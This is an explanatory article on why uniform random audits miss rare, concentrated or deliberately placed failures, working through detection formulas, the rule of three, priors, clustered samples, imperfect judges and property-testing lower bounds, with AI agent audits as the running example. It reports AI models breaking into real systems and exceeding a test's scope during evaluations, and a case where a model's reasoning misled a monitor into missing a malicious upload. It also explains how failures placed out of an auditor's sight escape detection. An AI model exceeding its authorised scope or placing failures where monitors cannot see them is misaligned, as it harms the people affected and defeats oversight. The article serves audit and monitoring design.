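# Why uniform random spot-checks miss rare and concentrated catastrophic failures

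## What a random spot-check measures

A random spot-check, or random audit, is an inspection of a random sample of cases, used to infer something about all of them. Accountants check a sample of invoices, food inspectors test a sample of products, election officials recount a sample of precincts, and AI developers review a sample of what their systems do. Most such audits come back clean, meaning that the inspector judged no case in the sample a failure. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who have an "innocent until proven guilty attitude" and for whom a defective item is an unusual event. Inspectors therefore need to know what they can conclude from finding no failures.

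An inspector who finds no failures in a random sample may conclude that failures are not common. But the clean sample puts no limit on the harm that the remaining failures could do, and it is weak evidence about failures that occur only in a few unusual circumstances.

### Cases, failures and distributions

Suppose a company's AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, takes 10 million actions in a year. An auditor draws 3,000 of those actions at random from the log and reads each one. Each action is a *case*, the unit the auditor passes or fails. A *failure* is a case that breaks the audit's standard. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a case drawn from a stated distribution is a failure. If 100,000 of the 10 million actions are failures, p is 1%.

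A single case is harder to define for language models, because they usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When the researchers took one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. So a case has to be a prompt together with one response, and a prompt that passed once may still fail later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives every prompt its own underlying failure probability, which can be above zero even if the first few responses were all fine.

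*Severity* is how much harm one failure does, and p does not measure it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists things that Claude models did on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form that they should have left alone. Anthropic judged these much less severe than the break-ins to other organisations' systems that it had disclosed earlier in the year. Counting failures would give a form submission and a break-in equal weight. Severe failures can also be hard to find among ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 randomly drawn tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent in the example would take 80,000 irreversible actions a year, and the auditor would read about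 24 of them.

The words "drawn from a stated distribution" also matter because the *audit distribution*, which the inspected cases come from, can differ from the *deployment distribution*, which the system encounters in use. The two are the same in the running example because the auditor draws from a complete log of real actions. They may differ when the cases come from a test written before release. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ meaningfully. Even those similar questions may not be the ones users ask.

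PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's sampling standard, points out that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot discover omitted ones. Anthropic had a similar problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found six where a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The search that assembled those runs had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a seventh harmful run in that set, which no sample from the original 141,006 could have contained.

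### The chance of catching at least one failure

One randomly drawn case is a failure with probability p, so it is sound with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes n independent draws, the chance that every one of them is sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of drawing at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) shows that when 1% of a population is in violation, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires 2,995 samples.

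The draws are independent only if the auditor puts each case back and might read it twice, which real auditors do not do. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives the exact formula for draws without replacement. If b of N objects are bad, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one bad object is 1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n objects out of N. The correction matters when the sample is a large part of the whole. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 bad precincts among 400, an auditor needs to draw 103 precincts without replacement, or nearly 120 with replacement. For 3,000 actions out of 10 million, the two formulas give almost identical results.

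The chance of catching a failure is never more than n times p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If n is well below 1/p, that product is well below one, and the audit will probably come back clean even though the failures are there. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats 1/n as the resolution of a test for this reason, warning that with n samples per problem, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The same arithmetic applies to failure rates.

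The shortcut overstates the chance once np gets close to one. Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

For the auditor who reads 3,000 of the agent's 10 million actions, the numbers come out as follows.

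| Bad actions in the year | Failure rate p | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 30 | all but certain |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

If 1% of actions are bad, the auditor has about a one in 12 trillion chance of missing all of them. If exactly one action in the year is catastrophic, the auditor has a 0.03% chance of drawing it. With one such action and one audit every year, the auditor would take about 3,300 years on average to catch the first one.

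### Why auditors sample at random anyway

Random sampling is still a useful tool. The formula contains only p and n, and the randomness comes from the auditor's draw, so it holds regardless of how the system works, why it fails or whether its failures resemble one another. It applies equally to a ledger, a slaughterhouse and a neural network that nobody understands. The random draw also lets an auditor use a clean sample to set an upper limit on the failure rate. An auditor who reads whatever looks suspicious may well find more failures, but cannot easily infer from them how common failures are overall. The PCAOB recommends sampling especially for accounts about which the auditor has no special knowledge, and most people have no special knowledge of a large AI system.

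Random spot-checks also have the advantage that the required sample does not grow with the population. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand with a fixed share of black grains, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. Reading 3,000 random actions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if 0.1% of actions are failures, whether the agent took 10 million actions or 10 billion. A rule that fixes the percentage can make the sample too small when the population is small. Rivest mentions that some US states, including California, required election officials to audit a set share of precincts, such as 1%. In a county with 400 precincts, that means checking four, and if ten are corrupt, the check has only about a 10% chance of including one of them.

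The sand comparison, though, holds the *share* of black grains fixed. If the *number* is fixed instead, at one catastrophic action, the auditor is less likely to find it in a bigger population. Among 100 million actions, the chance falls from 0.03% to 0.003%. Rivest acknowledges that determining whether any fraud occurred would, in the worst case, require testing every object, so he looks only for large-scale fraud.

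This trade-off is reasonable in an election, because changing the result usually requires corrupting many precincts. In Rivest's example, a candidate wins by 1% in a county of 400 precincts, and he assumes that nobody would alter more than a fifth of the votes in any one of them. Changing the result then takes about ten precincts, so an auditor can choose a sample large enough to probably include at least one of them. The trade-off looks much worse when a single failure can be catastrophic. For a similar reason, the PCAOB tells financial auditors to individually examine any item for which accepting sampling risk is not justified, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable total.

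### Rare, concentrated and placed failures

A *rare failure* is one whose rate is well below one divided by the sample size. Suppose the agent unpredictably misplaces a decimal point in a payment once in several million actions. The auditor misses it because 3,000 draws are too few. Rare failures also occur in ordinary tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that one configuration of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, failed on an estimated 0.0254% of problems generated from a single school math template. That is about one problem in 3,900, so a test of 200 such problems would include a failure only about 5% of the time.

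A *concentrated failure* occurs only in a small, structured set of inputs or moments, but may be frequent within that set. Suppose the agent pays every invoice dated 29 February twice, handles all others correctly, and receives 200 invoices with that date in a leap year. The auditor has about a 6% chance of sampling any of those 200 in a leap year, and no chance in the other three years because no invoices have that date.

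Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute set for the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs (21%) of this one narrow test, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic found six harmful runs among its own 141,006, and four of the six came from a single scenario. Someone reading 3,000 of those 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of opening any of the six.

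A uniform sample from the full log is equally likely to catch one of 200 failures whether they share a date or are scattered across the year, because only their number affects the chance. But concentrated failures occur together when their conditions recur, so the yearly average badly understates the risk on that day. If the inspected cases come from somewhere other than real use, those conditions may never come up. An auditor who thought to check invoices from 29 February, however, would find the problem within minutes.

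A *placed failure* is a concentrated failure that someone, or the system itself, put in a particular place to avoid inspection. A dishonest employee who knows that the auditor reads only the main payments log might send fraudulent payments through an account that never appears in it. If the auditor instead drew uniformly at random from a complete log, the hiding place would not help, because every action would have the same 0.03% chance of selection. The employee could then lower the chance of being caught only by taking fewer bad actions. Rivest assumes that an adversary does this, corrupting no more objects than the goal requires. If the log is incomplete, the employee can also put the bad actions where the auditor does not draw. Anthropic's break-ins do not seem to be placed failures, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to evade oversight, and a misconfigured test environment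 had left the internet reachable.

### Failures that the inspector reads and passes

So far we have assumed that the inspector recognises every failure in the sample. Rivest assumes the same, which is reasonable when the check is a hand recount of paper ballots. *Judge sensitivity*, written s, is the probability that the inspector recognises a failure when shown one. A failure must be both sampled and recognised to be detected, so the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 actions read, an inspector who recognises half of the failures shown has a 78% chance of reporting at least one, down from 95% for an inspector who recognises them all.

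A larger sample can make up for that loss unless the sensitivity is zero. An auditor who cannot recognise the catastrophic action will pass it even after reading all 10 million. The PCAOB classes this as "nonsampling risk" and notes that failing to recognise a misstatement would make an audit ineffective even if it covered every item.

AI agents are often inspected by other AI models, and an agent's account of what it is doing can mislead the inspector. Anthropic ran a set of new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The monitors caught two but would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation. Sensitivity can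 therefore vary greatly between kinds of failure, and a figure measured on everyday mistakes may be far too high for the failure that matters most.

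## The rule of three: what a sample with no failures proves

The formula (1 − p)^n gives the chance of a clean sample when the failure rate p is known. An auditor who has read 3,000 random actions and found nothing wrong doesn't know p, and has to infer which failure rates could plausibly have produced the clean sample.

### Deriving the limit

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample. At some value of p, the chance of drawing n sound cases in a row falls to exactly 5%:

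(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the true rate were any higher, an audit of this size would have turned up a failure more than 95% of the time. The auditor therefore takes this value as the 95% upper limit on p. Taking the nth root of both sides gives its exact form:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the limit is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and its logarithm is about −4.61, so the limit rises to about 4.61/n.

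| Clean cases (n) | 3/n | Exact 95% limit | Exact 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 4.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.153% |

The approximation is poor for very small samples. After five clean cases it gives a limit of 60%, but the exact figure is 45%. With 3,000 cases the difference is negligible.

The auditor found no failures in a sample of 3,000 of the AI agent's actions, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Since the agent took 10 million actions that year, up to 10,000 of them could still have been bad, or about 15,000 at 99% confidence.

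### The rule in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, two years after a short note by Louis on the same problem. One of their examples is a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans easier to read. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients reacted. The rule puts the upper limit on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. The old agent would also have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report gives little reason to switch.

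In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to keyhole surgery, because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 for a series of about 750 patients to 12 in 100 for a series of about 25. Even if all 25 operations go perfectly, they are too few to show that the technique is safe.

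### Sampling from a finite population

Rivest's formula for draws without replacement gives a slightly tighter limit. The 95% upper limit is the largest number of bad cases, b, for which a sample of n from N cases has at least a 5% chance of missing them all. That chance is C(N − b, n) / C(N, n). In Rivest's county of 400 precincts, a clean sample of 103 gives a limit of 9 corrupt precincts, compared with 11 under the formula for draws with replacement. For 3,000 actions out of 10 million, both formulas give about 9,980.

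If the log contains only one bad case, the chance that a random sample includes it is n/N. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor must read 95% of the log, or 9.5 million actions.

### What 95% confidence means

In classical statistics, 95% confidence in a limit on the failure rate means that a system worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). Suppose a company audited 100 agents that each failed on 0.1% of their actions, using enough tests for 95% confidence in a 0.1% limit. About five of those audits would find no failures.

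This is different from a 95% probability that a particular agent's failure rate is below the limit. Suppose the company audits 1,000 agents, of which 900 fail on 0.11% of their actions and 100 never fail. About 33 of the faulty agents pass, along with all 100 that never fail. The auditor reports a failure rate below 0.1% for all 133 and is wrong about a quarter of them. The 95% confidence level still holds, because fewer than 5% of the faulty agents passed. The share of passing agents that are faulty also depends on how many agents were faulty to begin with, which the auditor doesn't know.

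The limit is an upper bound on p, not a best guess. The clean sample allows 10,000 bad actions a year, but the true number could be zero. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, find the rule too pessimistic for comparing treatments and suggest 2/(5n) as an estimate, which gives about 1,300 bad actions a year for the AI agent. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%. Their estimate is 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing would also see no avoidable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time. This kind of estimate is useful when someone has to pick a single number, but it doesn't limit how high the true risk could be.

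### Adding a prior

To say how probable a failure rate is, the auditor needs a *prior*, which is how likely each rate was before the audit. The auditor then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior weight of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a sample of n would contain no failures at that rate. Rescaling the products to sum to one gives the *posterior*, which is how likely each rate is after the audit.

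The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. The chance that the next m cases are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = [1/(n + m + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Setting m = 1 gives the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After n clean cases, the chance that the next one is a failure is 1/(n + 2). For the AI agent, that is 1 in 3,002. The chance that the next 3,000 actions are all sound is just over 50%, and the chance that all of the year's remaining 9,997,000 actions are sound is 0.03%.

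A uniform prior barely changes the upper limit. The posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n+1), so the 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1), as if the auditor had read one more clean case. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, points out that a Bayesian can say p is probably below 3/n, which the classical argument does not allow.

The rule of three puts a 95% upper limit on the underlying failure rate. The number of failures in the next n cases also varies by chance, so three is not a 95% upper limit on that count, though the rule is commonly misread that way (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*). Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule as a reminder that, after no events among n patients, three events among another n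 would be quite possible. Under a uniform prior and a large n, the posterior chance of at least k failures in the next n cases is about one in 2^k. The count therefore exceeds three about 6% of the time and four about 3% of the time, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

### The dispute over priors

The uniform prior gives even odds that the agent fails on more than half of its actions, which few people would say they believe. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and add that other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts extra weight on failure rates near 0 and near 1. A clean sample eliminates the weight near 1 and leaves the weight near 0, so the 95% upper limit drops to about 1.9/n. For the AI agent, the limit falls from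 10,000 bad actions a year to 6,400 on the same evidence. Tuyl and colleagues prefer the uniform prior, and note that only one other common choice agrees with the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues prefer an *informative* prior, one based on existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they assume an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that reassurance comes from the prior, which is much more optimistic than those two assumptions suggest. The curve they fit to them implies an even chance that the new agent's risk is below roughly one in a billion, an assumption few doctors would accept for an untried drug.

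They do have a good argument against using the upper limit as an input to other calculations. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the baby's chance of having the disorder is only about 2%, compared with about 5% under an informative prior. The limit was meant to be cautious, but it understated the danger to the child because a higher false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely.

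Browne and Eddings (2002) objected in letters to the journal. Browne offered 3/(n + 1.7) for researchers who refuse to choose a prior. It is within about 1% of the exact limit, even for samples as small as three. Eddings proposed keeping every value of p that makes the clean sample at least one-twentieth as likely as the best-fitting value does. The largest such value is the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and finding it requires no prior. Winkler replied that prior knowledge matters most in small samples, and that people making decisions need a probability.

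A clean audit can provide almost no evidence about whether an agent never fails catastrophically or does so very rarely. Suppose an auditor thinks an agent is equally likely to never take a catastrophic action or to take one in every million actions. The second kind of agent would pass an audit of 3,000 actions 99.7% of the time, so a clean audit raises the probability that the agent is flawless only from 50% to 50.1%. The same audit would easily distinguish a flawless agent from one that fails on 1% of its actions, because the latter would almost certainly fail at least once during the audit.

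An auditor can also use a prior without specifying all of it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the auditor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculate the worst result from any prior consistent with them. Suppose the auditor has good grounds for 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, and assumes nothing else. By their formula, after 3,000 clean actions the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is at least 72%. Before the audit, it was already at least 67%. The 72% comes from the worst case, in which the other 10% of the prior probability is on a failure rate of about 0.034%. A system with that rate has a fair chance of passing the audit but would probably fail in the next 3,000 actions.

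### Cases that come in clusters

All these limits assume that the auditor picks individual cases independently at random. But auditors often save effort by taking whole groups, such as work sessions or many test prompts written from one template. Cases in the same group tend to pass or fail together, so each extra case from a group adds less information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). If each group has g cases, the design effect is 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Dividing the sample size n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 cases per group and ρ = 0.1, where the design effect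 is 3.4. If the auditor's 3,000 actions came from 120 sessions of 25 actions each, with the same ρ, the effective sample size would be about 880. The limit would rise to 0.34%, or 34,000 bad actions a year. If every session were either entirely good or entirely bad, each would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for perfectly correlated groups. The effective sample size would then be 120, and the limit would be about 2.5%.

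*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that the design effect is an approximation for variances, so these adjusted limits are rough. The auditor also can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because every case has the same result. The estimate has to come from other data, and ρ varies a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, reports ρ = 0.258 with about 20 responses to each prompt, which made 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss of effective sample size in people's votes on the Arena platform, where users rarely repeat a prompt.

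Reading a single unbroken stretch of the log can be even more misleading. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure makes another failure more likely on the next case. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of its actions overall, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed immediately by another. The failures then cluster in runs with long gaps between them, and 3,000 consecutive actions contain no failures about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if failures were independent. In the extreme case, where a failure always leads to another, every later case has the same result as the first, so a longer test adds no information.

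Salako and Zhao consider assessors who give only a 5% probability to tests being positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence these assessors can justify in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like a sign that the tests were all alike. This result depends on a very pessimistic prior. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much smaller if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults.

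### A judge that misses failures

An inspector with sensitivity s reports a failure on a given draw with probability sp, so the clean audit limits sp to 3/n. Dividing by s gives the limit on the failure rate itself:

p ≤ 3/(ns)

If the inspector recognises half of the failures, finding none in 3,000 sampled actions is consistent with up to 20,000 bad actions a year. If the inspector recognises one in ten, the upper limit rises to 100,000. As the share recognised, s, approaches zero, the sample no longer sets a useful limit on the number of bad actions.

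The auditor rarely knows s and has to measure it, for example by showing the inspector 20 known failures. If the inspector recognises all of them, the miss rate is at most 14% by the exact rule of three, so s is at least 86%. The limit on bad actions then becomes about 11,600. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can claim only 90% confidence in the combined result. The known failures also need to resemble the ones the auditor is worried about.

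When the inspector is an AI model, it may also flag sound cases as failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out the general correction, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of cases flagged, then divides the result by the sensitivity, s, minus the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms, this is the same as dividing by s. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the inspector is barely better than chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the inspector's error rates from cases that humans have also labelled, and widens the final interval to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. It treats the human labels as the truth, so its method cannot correct for failures that the humans also miss.

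### A system that changes after the test

The limit applies to the system that produced the inspected cases. Suppose the developer updates the AI agent every month and the auditor's 3,000 actions are spread evenly over the year. The limit of 0.1% still holds for the whole year, but each monthly version contributed only 250 cases, so the limit on any one version is about 1.2%. A version released after the audit contributed no cases, so the rule of three puts no limit on its failure rate. The developer may have good reasons to believe the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but those reasons have to come from outside the sample.

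### Stopping when the result looks good

For a single unbroken run, the rule of three still holds when an auditor reads actions one by one and stops once the clean run seems long enough. The limit 3/n falls below the true failure rate p only when n exceeds 3/p, and a run that long stays clean only about 5% of the time, whatever the auditor's reason for stopping. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation of this with products that were defective 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.3% of the time. Each of the 10,000 runs at each rate stopped just before the first defect, the worst possible moment, and 3/n was still above the true rate about 95% of the time.

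Starting again after a failure makes the rule of three unreliable. Suppose an agent fails on slightly more than 0.1% of its actions. Each fresh sample of 3,000 actions has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who discards every sample with a failure and draws another has about an even chance of getting a clean one within 14 attempts, and could then report a false upper limit of 0.1%. Searching a long log for a clean stretch has the same effect. At this failure rate, 100,000 consecutive actions contain about 100 failures, and almost certainly at least one stretch of more than 3,000 actions without any.

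An auditor who finds a failure can still report a valid limit on the failure rate by counting that failure. With one failure in the sample, the 95% upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For a sample of 3,000 actions, that corresponds to at most nearly 16,000 bad actions a year.

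## Property testing: why "close to correct" can still be catastrophic

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of individual actions that are bad. An auditor may also want to know about the log as a whole, such as whether it contains no failures or whether its entries are in time order. *Property testing* is the branch of computer science that studies how to answer such questions about a large object by reading only a small part of it. Its theorems cover every way of choosing what to read, so they can show whether a cleverer choice would do better than random sampling.

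### What a tester guarantees

The object being tested is a list of N entries, such as a log of actions or a table of a function's outputs for every possible input. A *property* is something that a list either has or lacks. The *distance* between two lists is the fraction of entries on which they differ. A list's distance from a property is the smallest fraction of its entries that must change for it to have the property. If that fraction is at least epsilon (ε), the list is *epsilon-far* from the property. Otherwise it is *epsilon-close*.

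For the AI agent's log of 10 million actions to satisfy the property "no action is a failure", every bad action would have to change. The log's distance from the property is therefore its failure rate. With 10,000 bad actions, that distance is 0.1%.

A *tester* is a randomised procedure that reads some of the entries and then accepts or rejects the list. The standard definition, which Goldreich (2016) sets out in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, has two requirements:

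- If the list has the property, the tester accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the list is epsilon-far from the property, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3.

The figure of 2/3 is arbitrary. Running the tester repeatedly and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error shrink exponentially.

Neither requirement applies to a list that lacks the property but is close to having it. The lecture slides in Raskhodnikova's *Sublinear-Time Algorithms* label this region "Don't care", and *Quantum property testing in sparse directed graphs* (2024) points out that the definition doesn't restrict how often a tester accepts such lists. If ε is 0.1%, a tester may accept a log with 9,999 bad actions every time. Acceptance therefore shows, at most, that the list is probably close to having the property.

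Computer scientists accept this gap because an exact answer usually requires reading nearly everything. In Goldreich's example of a majority vote, a sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε² is enough to distinguish a winner from a candidate who fell short by a fraction ε of the votes. But no small sample can distinguish a candidate who just won from one who fell a single vote short, even though people most want the right answer when an election is very close. If someone reads 10,000 of a million ballots at random, the chance of declaring a win differs between these two cases by at most one percentage point.

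For some properties, every input that lacks the property is still close to having it. One example is containing an even number of ones. Changing any one bit switches the count between odd and even, so every list of N bits is within 1/N of having the property. If ε is greater than 1/N, a tester can accept every list without reading any bits, although half of all lists lack the property.

Distance can also differ greatly from the number of faults an inspector can see. Suppose a storage error puts the second half of the agent's log before the first half. Half of the entries would have to change to restore time order, but only one pair of neighbouring entries is out of order. An auditor who compared 3,000 random pairs of neighbours would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Raskhodnikova uses a similar list to show why this test fails, then cites a better one that needs a number of reads proportional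 to (log N)/ε. When the distance is large, a test that chooses its entries well can therefore detect the error with far fewer reads.

### How much a test for zero failures must read

"No entry is a failure" is the simplest property to test. The tester reads 2/ε random entries and rejects the list if any of them is a failure. A list with no failures always passes. An epsilon-far list passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than e^(−2), or about 14%, and so below the one-third that the definition allows. Reading 3/ε entries lowers the bound to 5%, which is the rule of three.

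No tester can succeed with far fewer reads. Raskhodnikova (2025) proves this in *Sublinear Algorithms* by dividing the list into 1/ε blocks of equal size and filling one block, chosen at random, with failures. The list is then ε-far from having no failures, so the tester must reject it with probability at least 2/3.

Compare this with a list that has no failures, which the tester may reject with probability at most 1/3. The tester behaves in the same way on both lists until it reads an entry from the bad block. Each read has a chance of ε of landing in that block, so the chance that any of q reads does so is at most qε. This gives

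chance of rejecting the bad list ≤ 1/3 + qε

For the left side to reach 2/3, qε must be at least 1/3. The tester therefore needs at least 1/(3ε) reads.

The argument holds however the tester chooses its entries, even if it picks each one after seeing the previous ones, because sound entries give it no clue to where the unsound ones are. Uniform random sampling is therefore within a small constant factor of the best method, unless the auditor has some idea where failures are likely to be. *A basic lower bound for property testing* proves that the number of reads must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε for every non-trivial property, meaning one that some lists have and others are far from having.

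Quantum computers are an exception. *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* (Montanaro and de Wolf, 2018) describes a quantum tester for this problem that needs only about 1/√ε queries. But the tester must query many entries at once in superposition, which is impossible when each query is a person reading a record.

To rule out even one failure, the auditor has to set ε to 1/N, which makes the lower bound N/3. For the agent's log, the auditor has to read at least 3.3 million actions, even if they accept being wrong a third of the time and raising false alarms about logs with no failures. If the log becomes ten times longer, the auditor has to read ten times as many actions.

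### A three-query test with the same gap

Testers for more structured properties can seem much more powerful. The best-known example concerns *linear* functions. Take a function f that turns a string of 20 bits into a single bit. It is linear if it always reports whether some fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Equivalently,

f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y)

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying.

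Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test for linearity in 1993. The tester picks x and y at random, looks up f at x, y and x ⊕ y, and accepts if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y). A linear function always passes, and Montanaro and de Wolf explain that a function that is ε-far from linear fails with probability at least ε. Each run takes only three lookups and works without specifying which linear function f should be. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommends this result to readers who will remember only one from property testing.

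Now take a linear function on 20-bit inputs and flip its output at one input, z. The function has 2^20 inputs, or 1,048,576, so its distance from linear is just under one in a million. The test detects the fault if exactly one of the three inputs it looks up is z. Each of them has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576 of being z, so the test fails with a probability of about 3 in a million. (Occasionally two of the three inputs are z and the errors cancel, but this is rare enough to ignore.)

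The same holds for other small faults. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that a function's chance of failing the test is at most about three times its distance from linear. The chance is also at least that distance, so the test effectively measures distance and has no special ability to find a fault that affects very few inputs.

Running the test 1,000 times takes 3,000 lookups and gives a 0.29% chance of detecting the flipped value. Checking 3,000 random inputs against a table of the right answers would give almost exactly the same chance. To reach a 95% chance, the tester needs about 1.05 million runs, or 3.1 million lookups, which is three times as many as it takes to read the whole table once.

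But the function gives the wrong output every time it receives z. If a controller uses this function to decide whether to open a valve, and z is the input for dangerously high pressure, the controller makes the wrong decision whenever the pressure is dangerously high. Self-correction can repair this kind of fault by working out the value at z from the function's values elsewhere, but it relies on the structure of linear functions.

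### A tester for software bugs

The gap also matters in practical software testing. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) surveys approximate ways to check software, including methods that find errors with high probability if the density of errors is above ε.

*Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tester for data races. A data race is a bug in which two threads of a program use the same memory location without coordinating, and at least one writes to it. This can corrupt data. The tester reads randomly chosen stretches from a record of everything the program did. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, it has at least a 90% chance of finding a race if removing all the races would require changing at least 1% of the recorded events. The average record contained 297 million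 events, so for a record of that size the guarantee applies only if at least about 3 million events would have to change.

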